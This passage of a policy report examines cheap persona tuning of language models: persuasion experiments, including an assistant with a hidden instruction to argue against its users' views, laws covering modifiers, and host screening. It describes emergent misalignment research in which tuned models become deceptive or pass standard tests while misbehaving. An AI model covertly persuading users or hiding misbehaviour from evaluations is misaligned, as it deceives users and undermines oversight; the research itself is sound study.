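When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, participants could donate up to £1 to charity. A model raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and canvassers raised 7 pence more. When the team offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

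Newer models may also have become more persuasive than political advertising. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

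### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a particular conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built a service like ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject.

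During those eight weeks, some participants used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the ordinary assistant, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is within the margin of error, although a broader three-question measure found a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

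The timing favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. But even among people who had had a conversation within the previous day in which the subject could have come up naturally, the covert effect on the broader measure was less than a third of the open one.

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to argue its case. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. When it did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave it more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

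Velez and colleagues changed only the prompt, so a model tuned for persuasion might do better. If tuning raised the covert effect by half, as the reward model did for the small Llama, it would rise from 1 point to 1.5. A model that argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more, but users would be more likely to notice. They already rated this restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

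### The cost of a changed opinion

The cost of persuasion depends on recruiting people as well as on the model:

$$\text{cost per changed opinion} = \frac{a + g + D/N}{e}$$

Here $a$ is the cost of getting one person to start a conversation, $g$ the cost of running the model, $D$ any one-off training cost, $N$ the number of conversations, and $e$ the share of people who change their view and keep it.

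Chen and colleagues, using a prompted model, spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. In their experiment, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. The later figure gives an $e$ of 5%, assuming that people who click on an advertisement are as open to persuasion as paid participants.

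The table's figures for the tuned model are based on the assumptions that $e$ rises by half to 7.5%, the human conversations cost $135,000, and the running cost stays at $0.05. Writing and scoring 12 replies at each of seven turns would cost about $0.035 at Tinker's prices for Qwen3-8B, if each reply is 200 tokens long and a reward model of the same size reads 1,500 tokens to score it.

| | Cost per conversation | Cost per changed opinion |
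|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | $3.68 | $74 |
| Prompted model that costs nothing to run | $3.63 | $73 |
| Prompted model, with recruitment at half price | $1.87 | $37 |
| Tuned model, 10,000 conversations | $17.18 | $229 |
| Tuned model, 100,000 conversations | $5.03 | $67 |
| Tuned model, 1 million conversations | $3.82 | $51 |

Tuning pays for itself only after about 73,000 conversations. If simulated listeners could replace the human data for almost nothing, the tuned model would cost about $49 per changed opinion from the start. Halving recruitment costs would save more than that replacement, while making the model free to run would save only a dollar.

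These figures count opinions that last a month. If only 14% of the immediate effect survives, as in the 2026 follow-up, the prompted model's cost rises to about $200.

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, more than their estimate for the chatbot. This comparison assumes that a video advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, while the chatbot keeps all of its own. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, much less than the chatbot.

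### Why reach may matter more than the model

Recruitment is also hard to scale. Chen and colleagues ran a second advertisement that offered people $1 to chat, and only 73 of the 8,253 Meta users it reached wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 changed votes. A better model could make each conversation more effective, but it would have no effect on the 99% of people who don't talk to it.

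The main exception is a company that already has users. It pays nothing extra to recruit them, so an open conversation would cost about $1 per changed opinion, and a covert instruction would cost almost nothing. A 1-percentage-point shift among 10 million users would be 100,000 people, which could matter in a close election. Cheap tuning makes a small developer's model more persuasive, but the developer still has to recruit users.

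### A Russian network with its own model

CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network, was probably running two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B on its own machines to write articles, according to the security company Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Running its own models meant it no longer had to rely on Western AI companies. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

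CopyCop's model was about the same size as the small Llama in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, but there is no sign that the network tuned it for persuasion or used it for conversations. CopyCop mainly used it to rewrite news stories with a pro-Russian slant. With its help, the network set up more than 300 websites in 2025, including fake local newspapers and fact-checkers, and expanded into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

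Most of those sites attracted little notice. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original stories or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future's earlier report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), also found that few people shared the network's AI-written articles.

Recorded Future still considers CopyCop's impact significant because some of its stories spread widely. These were targeted pieces, such as deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers promoted them to their existing audiences.

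The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another pro-Russian operation, whose operators used ChatGPT, a closed model, to write posts and hide signs that they were Russian. Most of the posts still got few views.

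## Which laws reach the people who retune a model?

Laws on advanced AI models rarely reach someone who tunes a persona for $44, because most of these laws depend on how much computing the training used. Laws on companion chatbots can reach that person, but usually only if the person also offers the persona to users. Hardly any rules cover flattery or political slant as such. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

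| Rule | What triggers it | Status | Does it reach a small modifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Computing used for the modification | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Almost never |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Effect on people | In force since February 2025 | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU chatbot disclosure duty | Direct conversation with people | In force since August 2026 | Yes, if they supply the assistant |
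| New York's companion law | Kind of product | In force since November 2025 | Yes, if they operate the service |
| California's SB 243 | Kind of product | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if they operate the service |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Kind of product | In force since July 2026 | Yes, if they provide the service |
| US order against "woke AI" | Sale to a federal agency | In force | Only if they sell to the government |
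| Three frontier AI bills in Congress | Mainly how advanced the model is | Not law | Probably not |

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is roughly the firm that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act mentions that people can tune one model into another but doesn't specify when the person who does so becomes a provider.

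Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

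For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computing as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. Tuning normally leaves $P$ unchanged, so a modifier crosses the line only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which puts the line at about 670 billion.

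If modifiers don't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't.

Maiya and colleagues trained each persona on about 14 million tokens. Allowing 18 million for a slightly longer run, an 8-billion-parameter model needs

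$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{6}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. A third of $10^{23}$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 40,000 times as many. To reach it, the modifier would have to train on 694 billion tokens, at a cost of about $306,000 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B.

| Modification | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt or steering vector | None | There is no training to count |
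| Rozado's right-leaning examples, on an 8-billion-parameter model | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | About 500,000 times |
| A persona trained on 18 million tokens | $8.6 \times 10^{17}$ | About 40,000 times |
| OpenAI's tuning of GPT-3 into InstructGPT | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | About 19 times |

The last row sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The tuning that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant would have fallen well below that, so the rule would not cover even older, more expensive preference tuning.

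The counting rules lower a persona's computing total further. For a model without systemic risk, only computing that directly updates the weights counts, so the total excludes the computing used to generate the teacher's answers. Someone who modifies a model with systemic risk would also have to count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discarded.

When someone tunes a model through a paid service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the service modified it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its customers' tuned models, while Tinker lets customers download theirs, so a Tinker customer looks more like a modifier than an OpenAI customer does.

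### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wanted most people who tune models to fall outside the rule. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. Even those who do become providers have to document only their own changes and the data they added.

The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models alike. Training a model ten times the size on the same examples takes about ten times as much computing, so a fixed threshold would apply to people mainly because they chose a large model.

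The guidelines call the rule forward-looking because more modifiers may reach its threshold as they use more compute. Personas, however, are being made with less and less training.

Some of the criticism predates the rule. In March 2025, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warned in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model can raise risks by weakening its safety features as well as by making it more capable. They cited research on removing safety training cheaply. A test based on how much computing a modification uses can't detect that kind of change.

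The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) points out that "significant change" still requires a case-by-case assessment. The one-third test is only an indication, and the guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. In theory, a modifier who uses little computing power but greatly increases a model's systemic risk could still count as a provider.

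A much lower threshold would do little about flattering or slanted personas, because a provider's basic duties concern documentation and copyright. Thousands of hobbyists would have to document their training data, but they could keep publishing the same personas. Williams and colleagues expected that regulators would mainly need to place duties on the original developers. They recommended starting with voluntary guidance for modifiers, with binding rules for those who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

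### Manipulation and disclosure in the EU

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has no computing threshold. It applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it professionally. A system breaks the ban if it meets three conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
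- It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or the effect, so a firm can't avoid it by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. When the European Commission proposed amending other parts of the Act, it confirmed that these bans were already in force.

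Maiya and colleagues' saboteur persona, which suggested making a partner feel guilty, might break the ban if someone sold it as a relationship coach. A flattering persona would be a harder case, because a regulator would probably need evidence of worse harm than the slight drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Evidence that the persona encouraged a user to stop taking medication would be one example.

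Covert political persuasion meets the first condition better than the third. An assistant that secretly argues against its users' views is deceptive, but a changed opinion about basic income is not obviously a significant harm. The effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment was also so small that a regulator would struggle to show that the assistant had distorted anyone's behaviour.

The EU's disclosure duty is easier to apply. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who supplies a chatbot has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Another firm, Cooley, says amendments that came into force in July postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delays don't affect the disclosure duty.

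But the duty doesn't cover the assistant's purpose. A commercial version of Velez and colleagues' covert assistant could be clearly labeled as AI while its purpose stayed hidden.

### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's AI companion law came into force on 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The operator must tell users that they aren't talking to a person and repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains. The operator must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users who show them to a crisis service.

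The New York law carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A companion app operator that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $450,000, about 10,000 times the cost of training the app's persona.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed on 13 October, requires similar disclosures and safety procedures and adds protections for minors. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they respond to users with suicidal thoughts.

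In California, anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

California's basic definition of an operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The definition doesn't depend on the operator's size or the amount of training, so it can include a person who only wrote a prompt for someone else's model and put the result in an app. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may also cover some chatbots that weren't built for purely social use.

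Coverage is uncertain for assistants that have a warm manner but are not meant as companions. The California law has exceptions, including one for stand-alone voice assistants, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that coverage may depend on whether a customer's repeated conversations count as "sustained". An operator who gives a homework helper a caring persona might therefore bring it under the law unintentionally.

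Both laws deal mainly with disclosing that an app is an AI and with responding to users in crisis. An app can do both properly and still agree with everything its users say.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules come closer to regulating a persona's emotional effect. A draft the government published at the end of 2025 targeted addiction and other psychological harms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It covered AI products that communicate and think in human-like ways and engage users emotionally. Carnegie found it unclear whether the draft applied only to companions or to nearly every chatbot.

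Five agencies issued the final regulations on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

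The duty to assess a service before launch affects small operators most. In New York or California, someone can train a persona and offer it to users the same day if the notices and crisis procedures are ready. In China, the same person must first complete an assessment, which could easily cost more than the training.

### Who is liable when three firms are involved?

Suppose Alibaba releases a Qwen model, a modifier tunes it into an adoring companion and uploads the adapter, and another firm runs the companion in an app. A user in California follows the companion's dangerous advice and is injured.

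The companion law applies to the third firm, because that firm makes the service available. New York's law also applies to the operator, and China's rules hold the service provider liable, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. A modifier who only publishes an adapter is probably outside all three laws, but one who also runs the app has the operator's duties. Holding the operator responsible makes enforcement simpler, because the operator is the easiest of the three parties to find.

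Each of these laws imposes its own duties. If the app displayed every notice and handled crises correctly but still gave harmful advice, the user would have to rely on ordinary liability law. Gunderson Dettmer notes that California's duties are cumulative, so complying with them doesn't excuse an operator from other legal obligations.

Under ordinary liability law, responsibility depends largely on who caused the harm and who could have prevented it. If the original Qwen model refused to give the advice and the tuned one gave it, the evidence would suggest that the modifier caused the harm. If both gave it, Alibaba's training would seem more likely to have contributed, though the app's owner could still be at fault for failing to test the product. The firms can divide the cost by contract, but companies that offer a model as a free download rarely promise to pay anyone's damages.

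A new EU product liability directive will make the modifier's position clearer. It treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists. Courts haven't yet decided whether giving a model a new persona is a substantial modification. The one-third rule in the Commission's guidelines won't settle this, because the guidelines don't apply to liability law.

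The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, has drafted a liability bill for frontier AI that would have American states adopt a similar distinction. The bill defines a "substantial alteration" partly as a modification, by someone other than the developer, that materially changes what the model can do. Because this definition depends on the modification's result, it could cover a cheap change that falls below a computing threshold. The draft binds no state, and an 8-billion-parameter companion is unlikely to count as a frontier model.

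### Selling to the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency could therefore buy an assistant that argues for one side when asked, but not one that does so secretly.

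Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, according to the news site MeriTalk. A vendor that breaks the terms risks losing the contract. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

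There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Civil servants serve people of every political view, and a hidden slant in a widely used assistant could affect thousands of letters and reports. Schaul's test results lend some support to this concern. The government is also acting as a customer, and doesn't restrict what companies sell to anyone else.

The order is less neutral than its principles. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, which it blames for suppressing or distorting facts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DEI was the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). A firm that wants federal contracts therefore has a stronger reason to remove one political side's assumptions than the other's. Axios found the later guidance less political than the order and closer to ordinary rules for high-risk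 contracts.

Neutrality is also hard to verify. Vendors can supply training summaries and evaluation scores, but under the guidance, agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to CDO Magazine. Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results, as they did for Gab's Arya.

The order matters to a small modifier only if a federal agency is a customer. Someone who sells a partisan assistant to the public can ignore it, and a general US ban on political slant would be hard to defend in court under the First Amendment.

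### The frontier bills in Congress

Congress is considering three proposals to regulate the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026).

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
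- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

Whether a bill reached people who modify a model would depend on which models it covered. The July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The persona in the example used about 100 million times fewer. The official in charge could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would narrow its reach further.

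Coverage is less certain for a persona built on a very large open-weight model. The July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised, counted later "substantial modifications" towards the total and gave the regulator 180 days to write criteria for them. If a base model had already passed $10^{26}$ operations, a modifier's duties could depend on those criteria, even if the tuning itself used little compute.

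The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act could affect modifiers indirectly. A developer that might have to pay for what its model does after someone retunes it would have a reason to stop releasing weights, or to release them only under certain conditions. Small modifiers could then lose access to the best new American base models, even though they would have no legal duties of their own.

None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a companion app in New York or California would still have to follow its state's rules.

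## What can model developers, hosts and auditors see and stop?

A host can read a persona's prompt and conversations, and can close the account behind it. A fine-tuning service can also inspect the training data and test the finished model. Neither can monitor the persona after the customer moves it to another machine. Outsiders can still test any assistant that is open to the public, wherever its weights are stored. But most checks that services describe screen for content such as violence and hate, so a flattering or slanted persona could pass them.

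### Visibility in four settings

| Setting | Who holds the training data | Who holds the weights | Who holds the conversations | Who can refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a hosted model | There is none, but the host holds the prompt | Host | Host and deployer | Host |
| Tuning through a hosted service | Service and modifier | Service, and the modifier if downloads are allowed | Whoever hosts the finished model | Service, then the host |
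| Open-weight model on rented machines | Modifier, on the rental company's disks | Modifier | Deployer, on the rental company's machines | Rental company |
| Open-weight model at home | Modifier | Modifier | The person running it | No one after the download |

Hosts have the most control. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It couldn't do either with a downloaded model. Microsoft filters prompts and answers on its Azure cloud service, although customers can adjust the filters. The default categories include hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so an instruction to agree with everything the user says would probably pass.

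A company that rents out GPUs can see a customer's account, their payments and whether the machine is busy. It could inspect the files, but people run their own models partly for privacy, which also hides harmful personas. A 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency, lists using a model without sharing data with third parties as one of the benefits of open weights.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments can still control open-weight models, because users have to download them from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service. US law can reach those companies, though not offshore ones. The argument is stronger for very large models than for personas, since many people can run an 8-billion-parameter model on their own computers.

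A persona run on a home computer usually talks only to its owner. An operator who wants thousands of users needs a web host, a payment processor and often an app store, and each of those companies can refuse service.

### What fine-tuning services check

A fine-tuning service can set rules for use, identify its customers, screen their training data and test the models they produce.

Use policies are hard to enforce once someone has downloaded a model. A Hugging Face user points out in a post that the acceptable use policy for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling covers the weights as well as access through the company's service. The company can't see whether someone with a private copy follows the policy.

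Identity checks help mainly after something has gone wrong. Microsoft's customers need an Azure subscription, which links each training job to a paying account. That can help an investigator find whoever modified a model, but it reveals little about their intentions.

Microsoft screens both the training data and the tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide to tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks for the same harms. If the model produces them too often, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the run. Microsoft keeps only the pass-or-fail result of these tests, which protects customers' data but leaves little evidence of why a model passed.

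OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The categories don't include sycophancy. They do include "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for ideology that violates its policies, but that wouldn't clearly cover ordinary conservative or liberal views. These checks will matter less as OpenAI winds down its tuning service.

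Automatic screening can also stop harmless projects. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the service rejected a clean file as unsafe and that OpenAI hadn't explained what triggers such blocks.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, offer a way to check for flattery in training data. The screen compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway:

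$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ the training answer, $y'_i$ the model's own answer, $a$ the average activation over an answer, and $\hat{v}$ the persona vector scaled to length one. Suppose a training answer scores 3.1 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer scores 0.8. The difference of 2.3 suggests that training on this example would make the model more flattering. If both scored 3.1, training on the example would do little to change how flattering the model is.

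Lambert reports that this measure can flag individual examples that ordinary content filters miss. A trainer can also add the vector to the activations during tuning, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait from the data.

The screen would suit character training, because the rejected answers in each preference pair already come from the model being tuned. But it can't show whether the customer wants the trait. A service that found flattery in the data for a romantic companion would still have to decide whether to allow it.

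*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related screen for preference data, which ranked examples by how closely they matched the change in the model's activations during tuning. Removing 60,000 examples didn't make the model less sycophantic, perhaps because many examples each contributed a little. The screen used a direction other than a persona vector, so the result doesn't refute the original method, but it shows that removing the most suspicious examples may not be enough.

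### Predicting problems before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict problems without access to a model's activations. They tuned 17 models on various datasets and recorded which of 16 problems, such as sycophancy and deception, became more common. In their system, a language model reads a sample of the data and rates how strongly it encourages each problem. A simple statistical model then combines that rating with three other signals, including how often the problem appeared after other training runs.

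Given one case where a problem appeared and one where it didn't, the system rated the first as higher risk about 80% of the time. Leading language models that predicted from reading a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%, where 50% is chance.

The system is useful for deciding what to test, but too inaccurate for deciding whom to refuse. It was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In the original test set, 22% of cases were harmful. If the system is equally accurate on both kinds, 100 cases from that set would produce about 15 correct warnings and 23 false ones. A real service would probably have a smaller share of harmful jobs, so a larger share of its warnings would be false.

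The team also used the system to remove examples from UltraChat, a widely used chat dataset. The tuned models chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice tests, but in an automated audit of open-ended conversations, the improvement was within the margin of error.

Screening can miss harmful data, and people can remove the safeguards in open-weight models.

### Harm that nobody intended

Tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code given in response to requests that didn't ask for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6%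 of the time on a broader set of 48.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that these models didn't show the same effect. One explanation is that the model infers from its training data what kind of character it should be. Supplying unsafe code suggests a malicious character when it's done secretly, but not when it's for a lesson.

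Nadaf found some support for this explanation in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful tuning, the model had a set of directions that separated reckless personas from cautious ones across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical fix. Nadaf's separate runs on code fit the explanation less well, because the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the original insecure version.

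Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader follow-up. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, using LoRA adapters, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If $r$ is the share of answers showing a behaviour, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it got worse by 40 points out of a possible 80. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

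| Model | All eight behaviours | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The base model matters, although each combination was trained only once. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because its unusual design left much of the network not covered by the adapter. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score.

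Tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which is reassuring for most people who build personas. However, some of the harmful datasets contained plain bad advice, which someone building a money coach from unchecked forum posts could include by accident.

A small amount of bad data may matter, depending on which examples it contains. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), up to 60% of answers were misaligned after training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples, but only 20% were after training on another selection of the same size.

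Personas may pose a particular risk because training them deliberately changes a model's character. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models tuned towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The tuning shifted every personality and behaviour measure in the study, including those of empathy and moral decisions.

No one knows how often ordinary tuning accidentally causes broad misalignment. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists this as one of its questions and offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits.

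### Why inexperienced modifiers may miss it

A beginner will probably test whether a caring persona sounds caring, but has no obvious reason to check whether it has also become deceptive. Even someone who repeats the original eight questions could be misled. In Domingues and colleagues' experiment, models tuned on insecure code scored zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a tuned model can pass standard tests but misbehave when a conversation resembles its training data.

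Domingues and colleagues' full test has 3,202 items. Generating ten answers to each with Qwen3-8B and scoring them with two judge models would cost about $50, slightly more than the $44 training run. This estimate uses the same prices as earlier and assumes 300 tokens per answer and 800 per judgement. Besides paying for this, the modifier would need to test the original model for comparison, set up the software and understand the results.

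A fine-tuning service could do much of this more cheaply. It could test each base model once, reuse the results for every customer, and run the same tests on each tuned model before the customer downloads it.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can see how a model is used for longer if it offers the model as a service before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) proposes steps such as monitored access, hosted tuning and early access for vetted defenders. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, asking both whether the model is safe and whether society is ready for it.

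The post came about two weeks after the company released Inkling's weights. It describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small: internal evaluations, a study that tuned the models to assess their worst-case capabilities, and outside tests by four organisations. Handshake AI's test is the most relevant to companions, because it covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The other outside tests covered general misuse, dangerous weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. The company concluded that releasing Inkling would probably add no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

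Thinking Machines Lab followed the staged approach with Inkling 2 Small. On 5 November it made the model available for use and tuning on Tinker, but planned to withhold all downloads for about a week while outside testers finished checking its safety. In the meantime, the company could see every training job and withdraw access.

A week is long enough to find some obvious failures, but too short to learn how a companion affects people. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery took three weeks. Inkling 2 Small is too large for most home computers, so releasing its weights would mainly move personas from Thinking Machines' servers to other hosts' servers.

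Developers canntake back a model once they have released it. An unaffiliated user's *Inkling* page on Hugging Face offers a full copy of the first Inkling, which would remain available if Thinking Machines deleted its own copy. *Media Monitor* says Anthropic considers GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Developers also have no shared standard for when to release a model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

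Supporters argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI. Thinking Machines adds that they let outsiders inspect and revise a developer's choices. This is truer of a model's behaviour than of its training; Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the company's document about its training data. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American withdrawal would leave the field to Chinese models that may be less safe, and wants the US government to pay for safer open ones.

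Most of the debate over withholding new model weights concerns cyberattacks and weapons, where a more capable model can add new dangers. The case for withholding them is weaker for flattering or slanted personas, because public models can already play those roles and people can keep using copies they have downloaded.

### Records of where a persona came from

A provenance record lists the base model, adapter, training data and prompts behind an assistant. If researchers found a fault in one base model, such records would show which personas might share it. Cursor's customers could also have learned from one that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

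Modifiers could keep such a record cheaply. The copied Inkling page already identifies the exact version it came from, and software can compute a fingerprint for each file, which changes if anyone edits the file. A reasonable estimate for a small project is one hour of work at $50, which the modifier would normally pay.

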